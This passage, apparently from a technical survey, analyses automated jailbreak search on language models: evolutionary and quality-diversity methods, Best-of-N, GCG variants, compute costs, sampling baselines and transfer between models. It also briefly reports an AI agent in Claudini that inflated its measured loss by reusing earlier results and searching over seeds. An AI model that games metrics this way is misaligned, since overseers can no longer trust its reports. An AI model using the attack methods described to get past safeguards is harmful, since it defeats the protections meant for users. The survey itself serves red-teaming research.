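In most runs, up to eight of the 24 prompts in the first population came from attacks that had worked on earlier requests, and the strategy library carried over from one target model to the next. So for the median request, *REPRO* amounts to having a language model write variations on known jailbreaks and trying 24 of them.

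Evolution could still matter for the harder requests, which took up to 5,589 queries. To test this, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the stored attacks, reset the strategy weights, and switched off one component at a time, with 50 requests and up to 100 iterations each.

| Version | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
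| No elitism | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of failed attempts | 100% | 94% |

Without crossover, the search succeeded on five fewer requests on one model and four fewer on the other. None of the individual differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each version ran only once. On GPT-4o mini, however, the five versions do differ significantly when tested together. Evolution probably helps with the last tenth of requests. Every version succeeded on the other nine tenths, using the same rewriting model, seed and strategy library. A version that kept writing new variations of the seed, without selecting parents, would show how many requests need evolution.

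The 100 percent success rate is also in doubt because the judge, Qwen3-8B, may be too lenient. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had two other models re-judge 365 answers, Qwen3-8B had accepted 237 as harmful, while Mistral-Small accepted 223 and GPT-4 accepted 189. These counts make Qwen3-8B the most lenient of the three, although Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded it was the strictest. GPT-4 confirmed 183 of Qwen3-8B's 237, or 77 percent. Because each search stops at the first accepted answer, some of the quick successes may be harmless answers that the judge misread.

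### Results on newer models

The newest Claude model among *REPRO*'s targets is 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. A June 2026 study of two later Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covered 7,826 intents and used three models to re-judge the results. It included tree search, a close relative of these methods in which an attacking model branches out from promising prompts and prunes the rest, but without crossover. Tree search had a success rate of 11.5 percent on Opus 4.8. The gap between 11.5 and 100 percent probably reflects better-defended targets, stricter judging and different stopping rules, but the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

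In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose prompt optimizers from DSPy, an open-source toolkit normally used to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. The search changes only the system prompt, which starts as a one-line instruction to always answer the question. GPT-5.1 rates the danger of each answer from 0 to 1, and the optimizer tries to raise the average rating over a set of harmful requests.

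| Optimizer | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Qwen 3 8B went from refusing almost everything to giving mostly dangerous answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed less, but its average score still rose sevenfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with such a high score that the one-line instruction accounts for most of its final score.

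GEPA, the evolutionary optimizer of the three, keeps a varied set of candidates and has a language model reflect on their failures. It never came first, and it did worse than MIPROv2 on two of the four models. GEPA ran on its "light" setting and MIPROv2 on "medium", so this isn't a fair test of evolution. SIMBA's results are more informative. It raised Qwen's score from 0.09 to 0.79 in at most four optimization steps, so a long process of selection can't explain much of the gain. More likely, a language model can easily write a system prompt that Qwen will obey.

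### Search compared with human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also used a language model to make mutations when they tested twelve defenses. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a sample of past attempts with their scores and wrote eight new candidates in each round. Because a yes-or-no score gives too little information to guide a search and log-probabilities weren't useful either, the researchers gave the rewriting model a numerical score, the target's outputs, and a critic's written comments. Unlike a classical genetic algorithm, the rewriting model can use written comments, so it does some of the selection itself.

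Across the twelve defenses, most attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search broke 69 percent, while more than 500 people in a contest with $20,000 in prizes broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the search missed attacks that people could find, but the comparison doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the search.

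The experiments provide less evidence about how search compares with gradients or reinforcement learning, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. They ran search and human attacks on the same eight defenses, reinforcement learning on the other four, and the gradient attack on only one of those four.

### Why populations collapse onto one kind of prompt

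A genetic algorithm with a single score tends to fill its population with relatives of one prompt. Suppose every parent is the better of two random draws, as in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, and the children are plain copies. If the best prompt and its copies make up a share $q$ of the population, at least one of them turns up in a draw of two with probability

$$q'=1-(1-q)^2$$

The share rises from one prompt in ten to about 19, 34, 57, 81 and 97 percent over five generations. Mutation slows this but doesn't stop it, because most mutated children still resemble their parents. Once all the prompts are alike, crossover only recombines near-copies.

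This happened in early versions of *ToxSearch*, an evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic answers. Shelar and Desell (2025) report that a fixed-size population quickly converged on a single topic and never found toxic responses. The population had settled on whatever scored slightly better at the start.

Collapse is also a problem when the search succeeds. A tester who wants to fix a model needs to know about its different weaknesses, and a hundred versions of the same role-play prompt reveal only one.

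### Keeping a winner in every cell

Quality-diversity search avoids this by making prompts compete only with similar prompts. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts prompts into a grid. The tester picks two or more kinds of label, such as the type of harm and the style of attack, and each combination of labels is a cell.

1. Pick a prompt from an occupied cell and mutate it.
2. Run the new prompt, score the answer, and work out which cell the prompt belongs to.
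3. If that cell is empty, or the new prompt beats the one already there, put the new prompt in the cell.
4. Repeat, and return the whole grid at the end.

If the bread example had one cell per role, prompt C would survive with its score of 3 because it is the only poet prompt. The search could then combine its role with B's instruction later. However, the search would also use queries on cells that may never produce anything. Cells preserve variety only in the chosen labels, so prompts with different roles could still all use the same trick.

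*Rainbow Teaming* applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks and kept one prompt in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) builds on it by keeping every prompt that a judge considers at least 60 percent likely to have drawn an unsafe answer. On Ministral 8B, *RainbowPlus* collected 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for *Rainbow Teaming*.

Most of that hundredfold difference arises because *RainbowPlus* keeps prompts that *Rainbow Teaming* would discard. The two sets of prompts were about equally diverse, as measured by word overlap. A fairer comparison uses only the best *RainbowPlus* prompt from each cell. On one dataset, those prompts succeeded 96 percent of the time, against 54 percent for *Rainbow Teaming*. Keeping more prompts per cell may not be the cause of that improvement, because Dang and colleagues also changed the scoring, from asking a model which of two prompts is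 better to rating each answer separately. Both methods began with 100 prompts from existing collections of harmful requests.

### Four generations of Gemma

Researchers can also use a grid to compare models, by running the same search on each and counting how many cells end in success. Mitra (2026) does this for four generations of Google's open Gemma models in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Each candidate combines one of six attack strategies, one of six ways of encoding the text, and one of 400 harmful requests. The grid has 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The success rate is the share of stored prompts whose answers a small Llama model classifies as both harmful and not a refusal.

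| Model | Plain requests | After the search (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 5.2% | 21.3 ± 3.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 5.2% | 19.0 ± 10.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 11.3% | 33.7 ± 1.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 4.6% | 12.3 ± 4.2% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than the models before and after it in every run. With only three runs per model, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Mitra claims only the direction of the difference. The plain requests show the same peak at Gemma 3, which makes the pattern more believable. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but notes that other changes in training could explain the result equally well. The models also differ in size.

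From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the pattern of success across categories changed more than the totals did. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83 to 2 percent, while success on misinformation requests fell only from 80 to 53 percent. A single-winner search on Gemma 4 would probably have settled on misinformation and revealed nothing about the other categories.

Success rates were 8 to 22 points higher after the search than for plain requests, but this difference doesn't measure what evolution adds. The plain figure is an average over all requests, while the grid keeps the best of many attempts in each cell. Each run tried 10,000 candidates, or about 35 per cell, so some cells could end in success by chance. Strategy, encoding and request can be combined in only 6 × 6 × 400 = 14,400 ways, so a run is large enough to try most of them. A random sample of 10,000 combinations, sorted into the same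 grid, might do nearly as well.

The same applies even more strongly to *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), which introduced this method. It used a single vague placeholder request and ran up to 30 generations of 30 candidates each, but there were only 36 main combinations of strategy and encoding, so a tester could have tried them all. The Gemma paper cites this earlier work as having established that MAP-Elites finds more diverse weaknesses than ordinary evolutionary search, but the earlier experiments ran only MAP-Elites.

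Selection did fail in one case from the earlier paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every type of attack with the same polite redirection, which the judge scored 0.4. Because no cell scored higher than any other, the search had no basis for selection, and running more generations made no difference.

The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. The first version of the Gemma paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, which gave rates of 34 to 69 percent. The revised version, from November 2026, counts only answers with harmful content, and the rates fell by half or more. A larger Llama model checked 46 of the answers that the small judge had labeled harmful, and labeled 34 of them harmful too.

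### Species instead of a fixed grid

A grid requires the tester to know in advance which differences matter. *ToxSearch* and its successor try to preserve variety without fixed labels. Llama 3.1 8B is both the target and the model that rewrites the prompts, and the score is the toxicity rating Google's Perspective API gives the answer.

To prevent the early collapse, Shelar and Desell let the population grow. Every prompt scoring within 30 percent of the current best counts as elite, however many there are, and the search deletes only prompts that score below 3 percent of the best. Prompts on one topic can then survive while those on another score higher. If the best score hasn't improved for several generations, the search picks more parents from outside the elite, and if the average score is falling, it picks more from within it.

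The rewriting model applies about a dozen operators to the parents. Some replace a single word with a synonym or an antonym, some insert a negation, one translates the prompt into Hindi and back, and others rephrase it completely. Two merge a pair of prompts, and these predate *REPRO*'s crossover, which Alotaibi and Ahmed describe as the first in this field in which a language model combines several parents. Shelar and Desell found that word substitutions gave the best balance between raising toxicity and doing so reliably. One of the merging operators seldom produced a child worth keeping, though its successes were precise. Complete rewrites, which gave the rewriting model more freedom, had more variable results and led to more refusals.

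Unlike the operators in most jailbreak searches, these can change what the prompt asks. In one of the paper's examples, a negation turns a question about avoiding manipulation in a business deal into one about manipulating others. *ToxSearch* therefore looks for questions that draw toxic answers as well as ways to get past a refusal, and the score may rise only because the questions are getting nastier.

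The successor divides the population into species. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, measure the distance between two prompts as

$$d=0.7\,d_{\text{meaning}}+0.3\,d_{\text{response}}$$

where the first term compares the prompts' embeddings and the second compares eight Perspective ratings of the answers. A prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. Each species holds at most 25 prompts, so a successful one can't crowd out the rest. Species that grow too similar merge, and the search stops spending queries on any species that hasn't improved for seven generations. Prompts that fit nowhere wait in a reserve, where they can form new species.

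Over five runs of 50 generations each, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The species version also covered more topics. Its toxicity advantage was limited to the highest-scoring prompts, since the cutoff for the top 5 percent was about 0.30 in both versions. This would be expected if most lines of descent never reach high scores and species preserve the few that do.

The comparison comes closer than most to isolating an effect of evolution, because both versions used the same rewriting model, operators and source of seed questions. But running both for the same number of generations doesn't guarantee the same number of queries. Shelar and Desell also report 1.0 as the highest toxicity found, without explaining how this fits with 0.73. They call the results preliminary and name a MAP-Elites archive as a baseline still to test.

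## How many queries each method needs

Published query counts range from a median of 24 for *REPRO* to 256,000 for a standard GCG run, but the counts are not directly comparable. Every *REPRO* query makes the target write a full answer, while nearly all GCG queries only make it compute the probability of a text chosen in advance. A fair comparison also needs a baseline without search, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes misbehave anyway.

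### Four kinds of cost

A forward evaluation runs the target once over a candidate input and returns a score. A full answer takes more computation because the model has to run again for each token it writes. Many searches also call other models, such as an attacker model that rewrites prompts or a judge that rates answers. Total computation includes all of these model runs and is usually measured in floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications). The number of answers will matter most to someone testing a model through a company's interface, and total computation to someone running an open model.

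For a model with $P$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens, a common approximation is

$$C_{\text{forward}}=2PT,\qquad C_{\text{backward}}=4PT$$

Llama 3.1 8B has about 7.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings, so a 256-token answer takes about $3.8\times10^{12}$ operations. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) used this approximation to compare attacks on that model with plain sampling, which sends the unaltered request repeatedly. One of the attacks was PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after seeing each answer. The table shows the compute used by one run at the paper's settings, which gave GCG 250 steps instead of the standard 500.

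| Method | Inputs tried | Full answers | Operations per step | Operations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 128,000 | 1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| AutoDAN | 12,800 | up to 20 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| PAIR | 20 | 20 | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Plain sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |

GCG tries the most inputs but needs the fewest answers from the target model. Plain sampling needs the most answers, but a thousand of them take less than a twentieth of GCG's computation. AutoDAN tries a tenth as many inputs as GCG but takes about twice the computation because its prompts are long. Reading one AutoDAN prompt takes about as much computation as writing three answers, while a GCG candidate takes about a sixth as much as one answer. In PAIR, the target's answer accounts for 4 percent of each step's computation, and the attacker model uses most of the rest.

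Dropping the gradient from GCG saves almost no computation. Each GCG step computes one gradient, which takes as much computation as three forward evaluations, and also runs 512 forward evaluations. The RAILS test in which bare random search matched GCG at an equal number of evaluations therefore also compared them at nearly equal computation. Zeroth-order estimates take much more computation, since they can need thousands of evaluations to match one gradient step.

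The totals in the table leave out the judge. A judge with 13 billion parameters uses about $6.7\times10^{12}$ operations to read a 256-token answer, more than the target uses to write it. Including the judge would nearly triple the computation for plain sampling and barely change GCG's. Running time also depends on more than the number of operations. Beyer and colleagues note that writing answers is slow for the number of operations involved unless the software produces many at once.

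### Repeated sampling as the null model

Because a chat model's answers are usually sampled at random, the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, then $N$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $p$ varies between requests, the expected success rate over a test set is

$$S(N)=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

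This is the natural null model for a search because it gives the success rate of a tester who learns nothing from earlier attempts. A search that gets $N$ answers per request has to beat $S(N)$, but many papers compare it only with $S(1)$.

Suppose $p$ follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, which has density $1/(2\sqrt p)$ between 0 and 1. Low values of $p$ are then the most common, though some requests succeed nearly every time. The expected failure rate is

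$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]=\int_0^1\frac{(1-p)^N}{2\sqrt p}\,dp=\frac{\Gamma(\tfrac32)\,\Gamma(N+1)}{\Gamma(N+\tfrac32)}\approx\frac{0.886}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The success rate is 33 percent after one try, 73 percent after ten and 91 percent after a hundred. From there, it takes a hundred times as many tries to cut the failures to a tenth. So a search that reports 91 percent after 100 answers, against a single-try baseline of 33 percent, may have contributed nothing.

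The average of $p$ isn't enough to calculate the success rate over repeated tries. If every request had $p=1/3$, at least one of ten tries would succeed 98 percent of the time. The failure rate falls more slowly in the Beta example because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are hard.

Beyer and colleagues measured the null model directly by sampling up to 1,000 answers to each request. Two of their four models have extra defenses. One is a Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers, and the other is a Llama 2 trained to switch to refusing after it has begun to comply. The table compares plain sampling with GCG, both at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

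| Model | Plain, 1 answer | Plain, 100 answers | Plain, 1,000 answers | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 44% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 32% | 45% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, retrained | 0% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

GCG nearly triples the success rate on Llama 3.1 in the usual comparison, where each method gets one answer. But sampling ten answers without GCG raises the rate to 31 percent, almost the same as GCG, with about one two-thousandth of the computation.

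With 50 answers, GCG succeeded more often than 1,000 plain answers on all four models. However, its search used as much computation as about 22,000 plain answers, which is more than Beyer and colleagues sampled. If the failure rate kept falling as it did between 100 and 1,000 answers, 22,000 plain answers would succeed about 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.1, 59 percent on Gemma, and 15 percent on each of the defended models. By this rough estimate, GCG beats plain sampling at equal computation on Gemma and the retrained Llama 2, but not on the other two.

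Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the searches improved their prompts, by sampling the same number of answers to the prompt from each step. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their first prompt. AutoDAN did very well on Llama 3.1, but its handwritten starting prompts already worked there. GCG's gains came from reducing refusals. On most models, the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals hardly changed, even when the search used Geisler and colleagues' judge-based loss, which should reward harm directly.

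Combining search with repeated sampling works better than putting nearly all the compute into the search. For this combination, Beyer and colleagues tried a score that favors inputs that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. After five GCG steps and 50 sampled answers, attacks using this score succeeded on 64 percent of requests to Llama 3.1, compared with 46 percent for the usual loss. The attack took about as much compute as 480 plain answers and succeeded slightly more often than sampling 1,000 of them. The score needs only the probabilities of the first token, so a gradient-free search could use it too.

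Judge errors affect all of these rates. Two people graded a sample of the flagged answers and confirmed 59 percent of those from single-answer attacks and 54 percent of those from runs with only one flagged answer. These figures are close, so false alarms don't explain why sampling does so well. However, the true success rates are probably lower than the table shows.

### Best-of-N

Plain sampling varies only the answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, a method that also varies the request by randomly changing its characters. The method gets one answer to each altered version and stops when a classifier flags an answer as harmful or after 10,000 versions. No version depends on how the earlier ones scored, so this is still random sampling, but over requests as well as answers.

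Best-of-N succeeded on 89 percent of 159 harmful requests with GPT-4o, 78 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates were calculated after people reviewed the flagged answers. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying 100 altered versions of each request succeeded for 41 percent of requests, compared with 0.6 percent for a single unaltered attempt.

The alterations accounted for much of this. With 500 tries each, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 24 percent with alterations and about 7 percent without. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20 percent of the time, so random variation in the model's answers also mattered.

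Best-of-N is therefore a harder baseline to beat than plain sampling, and it needs no more access to the model. Best-of-N may be less effective on recent models, though. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that static ways of disguising a request hardly worked anymore, and most remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's responses. But a fixed disguise is a weaker test than 10,000 random ones, so this result doesn't show how well Best-of-N would work on those models.

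### Whether the power law is real

Hughes and colleagues fitted their success rates with

$$-\log S(N)=aN^{-b}$$

When $S$ is close to 1, $-\log S$ is close to the failure rate $1-S$, so the formula describes failures falling as a power of $N$, as in the Beta example. The two differ at low success rates. When $S$ is 0.1, the failure rate is 0.9 and $-\log S$ is 2.3. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated the rate for models that ended with high success rates.

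*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed exponent. The requests still unbroken after $N$ tries are roughly those with $p$ below $1/N$. In the Beta example, the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$ is exactly $1/\sqrt N$, a power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$ is approximately normally distributed across requests, so very small values of $p$ are rarer than in the Beta example. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls with an exponent that increases as $N$ grows.

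In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B, $-\log p$ has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$ is then about 45 percent at $N=100$, 8 percent at 1,000 and 0.3 percent at 10,000. The first tenfold increase in $N$ divides the share by about 6 and the second by about 25, whereas a power law would divide it by the same factor both times.

Biroli tested the model by fitting it to 100 variants of each request and predicting the failure rate for up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier model by Feng and colleagues, which assumes a Beta distribution. Halder and colleagues reported that the power law eventually becomes exponential, and Biroli suggests an explanation. In a test set of $R$ requests, the failure rate depends only on the hardest request once the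 others have almost certainly succeeded, and it becomes $(1-p)^N/R$. This is exponential whatever the distribution of $p$, and the exponential decline starts later for larger test sets.

The evidence covers open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the input embeddings instead of changing characters. The main judge was also unreliable. In an audit on one model, a person agreed with only 14 percent of its flags. The predictions were just as accurate with a stricter judge, whose flags were correct 79 percent of the time. Biroli's result is also consistent with the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that were too low. A developer who extrapolates from 100 tries with a fixed exponent will probably underestimate how often 10,000 tries succeed.

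The null model doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because $S(N)$ holds for any distribution of $p$. Measuring the baseline at the same $N$ as the search is safer than extrapolating it.

### Whether the tries are different

The formula for $S(N)$ does assume that the tries are independent. A tester who has stored $M$ answers to a request, $k$ of them harmful, can calculate the chance that a random $N$ of them include at least one harmful answer:

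$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 2 of 100 stored answers are harmful, ten drawn at random will include at least one harmful answer 19 percent of the time. This figure predicts the success rate of ten new tries only if the stored answers came from independent repetitions of the same attempt.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that some of their own tries weren't independent. One of their attacks used the same prompt every time, and they had set the target model to temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely token. Its hundred answers differed only because of small numerical variations caused by how the server grouped requests, so they were effectively one try repeated a hundred times. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They now recommend reporting the number of distinct answers divided by the number of tries,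 $N$. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their corrected main results. It can reveal copied answers, but a model can also phrase the same refusal in a hundred ways, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the tries are independent.

It is less clear how much a new input adds over another answer to the same input. In Biroli's model, the two are equally valuable as long as each variant gets only a few answers, well under about eight on Qwen2.5-7B. Beyer and colleagues likewise found little difference between taking all the answers from the final prompt and spreading them over earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues found a large gain from altering the request, but they compared the altered requests with the original wording. These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from changing the original wording and less from using a different variant each time.

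### Cheaper gradient attacks

Gradient attacks have also become cheaper. Li and colleagues cut GCG's candidates per step from 512 to 64, which reduces a full run from 256,000 evaluations to 32,000. To make up for the smaller number, Faster-GCG changes GCG in three ways:

1. It penalizes tokens whose embeddings are far from the current one. This raised the agreement between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.
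2. It samples the higher-ranked substitutions more often instead of treating the whole shortlist equally.
3. It records every suffix it has tried and never tests one twice. Plain GCG wasted about 6 percent of its evaluations this way.

The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B. The success rate here is the average harm rating from two judges, using the best of ten suffixes for each request.

| Method | 32,000 evaluations | 256,000 evaluations |
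|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0% | 67.2% |

Faster-GCG matched the full GCG run with an eighth of the evaluations, and took 7 minutes per request instead of 49. But plain GCG lost only about seven points with the same reduction, so many of the evaluations in the full run added very little. The three changes also depend on each other. Without the record of past suffixes, Faster-GCG fell to 42.2 percent, well below plain GCG, presumably because it kept returning to the same few candidates.

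The improvement didn't carry over to the random-token test in *Claudini*, which gave every method $10^{17}$ operations per target. Faster-GCG's average loss there was about 10.8, compared with 4.43 for plain GCG. The search may get stuck on such unnatural targets because it stays close to the current token. Lapid and colleagues' genetic algorithm was the best gradient-free method, with a loss of 10.51, slightly better than Faster-GCG's.

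The AI agents in *Claudini* did much better. Each agent reads the existing algorithms and their results, writes a new version, tests it and repeats. The best of their algorithms reached an average loss of 1.85, against 3.23 for the best published method at its default settings. The agents mostly combined parts of known methods and adjusted the settings. Settings matter a great deal. An automatic search over settings alone lowered plain GCG's loss to 3.26, about level with the best published method at its defaults. So when a new attack beats an untuned GCG, the reason may be tuning.

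A budget per attack also leaves out the work of designing the attack. The agents ran about 100 experiments on five targets each, or roughly 500 full attacks before anyone used the finished algorithm. That adds little work per attack if testers then use the algorithm thousands of times, and the same is true of handwritten templates and *REPRO*'s stored strategies. Work can also go uncounted by accident. In one *Claudini* run, after the agent stopped finding real improvements, it began starting each attack from the best suffix of the previous one and searching over random seeds. Its measured loss fell sharply within the official budget, but the gain didn't hold on new targets.

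Request counts have the same limitation when a capable model directs the search, because they leave out the computation the model uses to plan its requests. For example, Anthropic's Anvil, a testing system built on Claude, needed 435 requests for its first substantial finding in one of three test areas, compared with about 102,200 for human experts, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

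### A comparison in like units

Like query counts, success rates are hard to compare across papers. Li and colleagues report 85 percent for PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B, while Beyer and colleagues report 36 percent on the same model, even with 50 answers per request. The two teams used different requests, judges and scoring methods, and possibly different budgets.

The table below therefore uses only Beyer and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B, which all use the same requests and judge. It gives the computation each search used as the number of plain answers the model could have generated with it, not counting the answers in the last two columns. Beyer and colleagues didn't report plain sampling with 50 answers at this temperature, so its entry gives the rates for 10 and 100 answers. BEAST is the beam search that builds a prompt from left to right. PAIR did no better than plain sampling by either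 measure, and AutoDAN's lead comes mostly from its handwritten prompts.

| Method | Search cost, in plain answers | Success with 1 answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 | 12% | between 31% and 44% |
| PAIR | 510 | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 2,300 | 21% | 52% |
| GCG | 22,000 | 32% | 65% |
| AutoDAN | 42,000 | 71% | 96% |
| GCG with judge-based loss | 92,000 | 37% | 68% |

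## Whether found inputs transfer to other models

A tester can avoid most queries to a closed model by searching on an open model, then trying the inputs found there on the closed one. This works only if the inputs transfer. An input found by searching on one model, the source, transfers if it produces the same kind of behavior on another model, the target, without further search there.

### What counts as transfer

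Transfer to other models is different from universality, where one input works for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized a single GCG suffix for 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it succeeded on 84 percent of 100 new requests to the same model, which shows universality but does not test transfer. Their tests on closed models involved both, because they used suffixes from open models on 388 new requests. A suffix could have failed there because of the new request or the new model.

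Rerunning a search on a new target, as Mitra did for four generations of Gemma, does not test whether inputs found on one model work on another. If the search succeeds on each model, the method works on all of them, but the inputs it finds may have nothing in common.

The most direct measure of transfer from model $A$ to model $B$ considers only inputs that worked on $A$:

$$T(A\to B)=\frac{\text{number of inputs that succeed on both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of inputs that succeed on } A}$$

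Many papers instead report the success rate on $B$ over all requests, which also depends on how well the search did on $A$. Either figure needs a baseline, because $B$ might answer the plain request anyway. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that an AutoDAN prompt found on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, a model more than 500 times smaller. But OPT-125m had no refusal training, so it may have given an unsafe answer to the plain request too.

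### One attempt or many

Transfer rates also depend on how many inputs the tester may try on the target. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), using a gradient-free search that produces readable prompts. In each of 15 rounds, an attacker model writes 16 prompts, and an open source model scores each prompt by the probability that its reply would begin by agreeing. A language model then compares the better prompts with the worse ones, and its comments go into the attacker's instructions for the next round.

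In the one-shot test, the target receives only the prompt that worked or scored best on the source model. In the multi-shot test, it receives all the prompts from the search, up to 240 per request. The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests. The first two columns of results use Llama-2-7B as the source, and the last uses the average loss of three open models.

| Target | One-shot | Multi-shot | Multi-shot, three sources |
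|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 94% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 62% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 10% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 6% | 56% |

The drop on o1-preview is probably chance, since it amounts to two requests and the model's answers varied between runs.

Sabbaghi and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the high multi-shot rates. The number of attempts might explain them, since 240 independent prompts, each with a 1.2 percent chance of success, would match the 94 percent rate on GPT-4o. A control with 240 prompts written by the same attacker model without scores would show how much the search on Llama 2 contributed. The scores clearly mattered on Claude and o1-preview, because changing only the source models raised the success rates several-fold with the same number of prompts.

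Even a few extra attempts raise the success rate. One of Zou and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5. When they tried up to four suffixes per request and counted any success, the rate was 87 percent.

### Why an input might transfer

An input may fail to transfer because the search has fitted it to one model's weights and tokenizer. If so, a longer search should eventually make transfer worse. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG on four open models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not get worse.

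Transfer between related models seems to depend on how specific the goal is. Zou and colleagues' suffixes for getting Vicuna-7B to comply with requests nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models too. By contrast, Hayase and colleagues' GCG prompts for making Vicuna-13B output exact harmful strings never worked on Vicuna-7B. Many inputs can make a model comply, and some of them presumably work on related models, but far fewer can make it output an exact string.

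An input may transfer because the two models represent text in similar ways internally, so it affects both similarly. In that case, even a meaningless suffix could transfer, and it should transfer best between similar models. An input may also transfer because it uses a strategy, such as role-play, that any capable model understands. Readable prompts should then transfer better than unreadable ones, and similarity between the models should matter less.

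### Text transfers better than vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same change in their internal vectors. Suppose the first model turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second model uses the same vectors, transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts $w$ to match:

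$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x)$$

Every ordinary input has the same effect on both models, so it transfers perfectly. But if someone adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. When $Q$ is a random rotation, the $\delta$ that works best on the first model is as likely to lower the second's output as to raise it. The average size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is about

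$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H=4{,}096$, this is 1.2 percent. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments mostly fit the prediction. They optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models and tried each prompt on other models with vectors of the same length. The prompts mostly didn't make the other models' answers more harmful.

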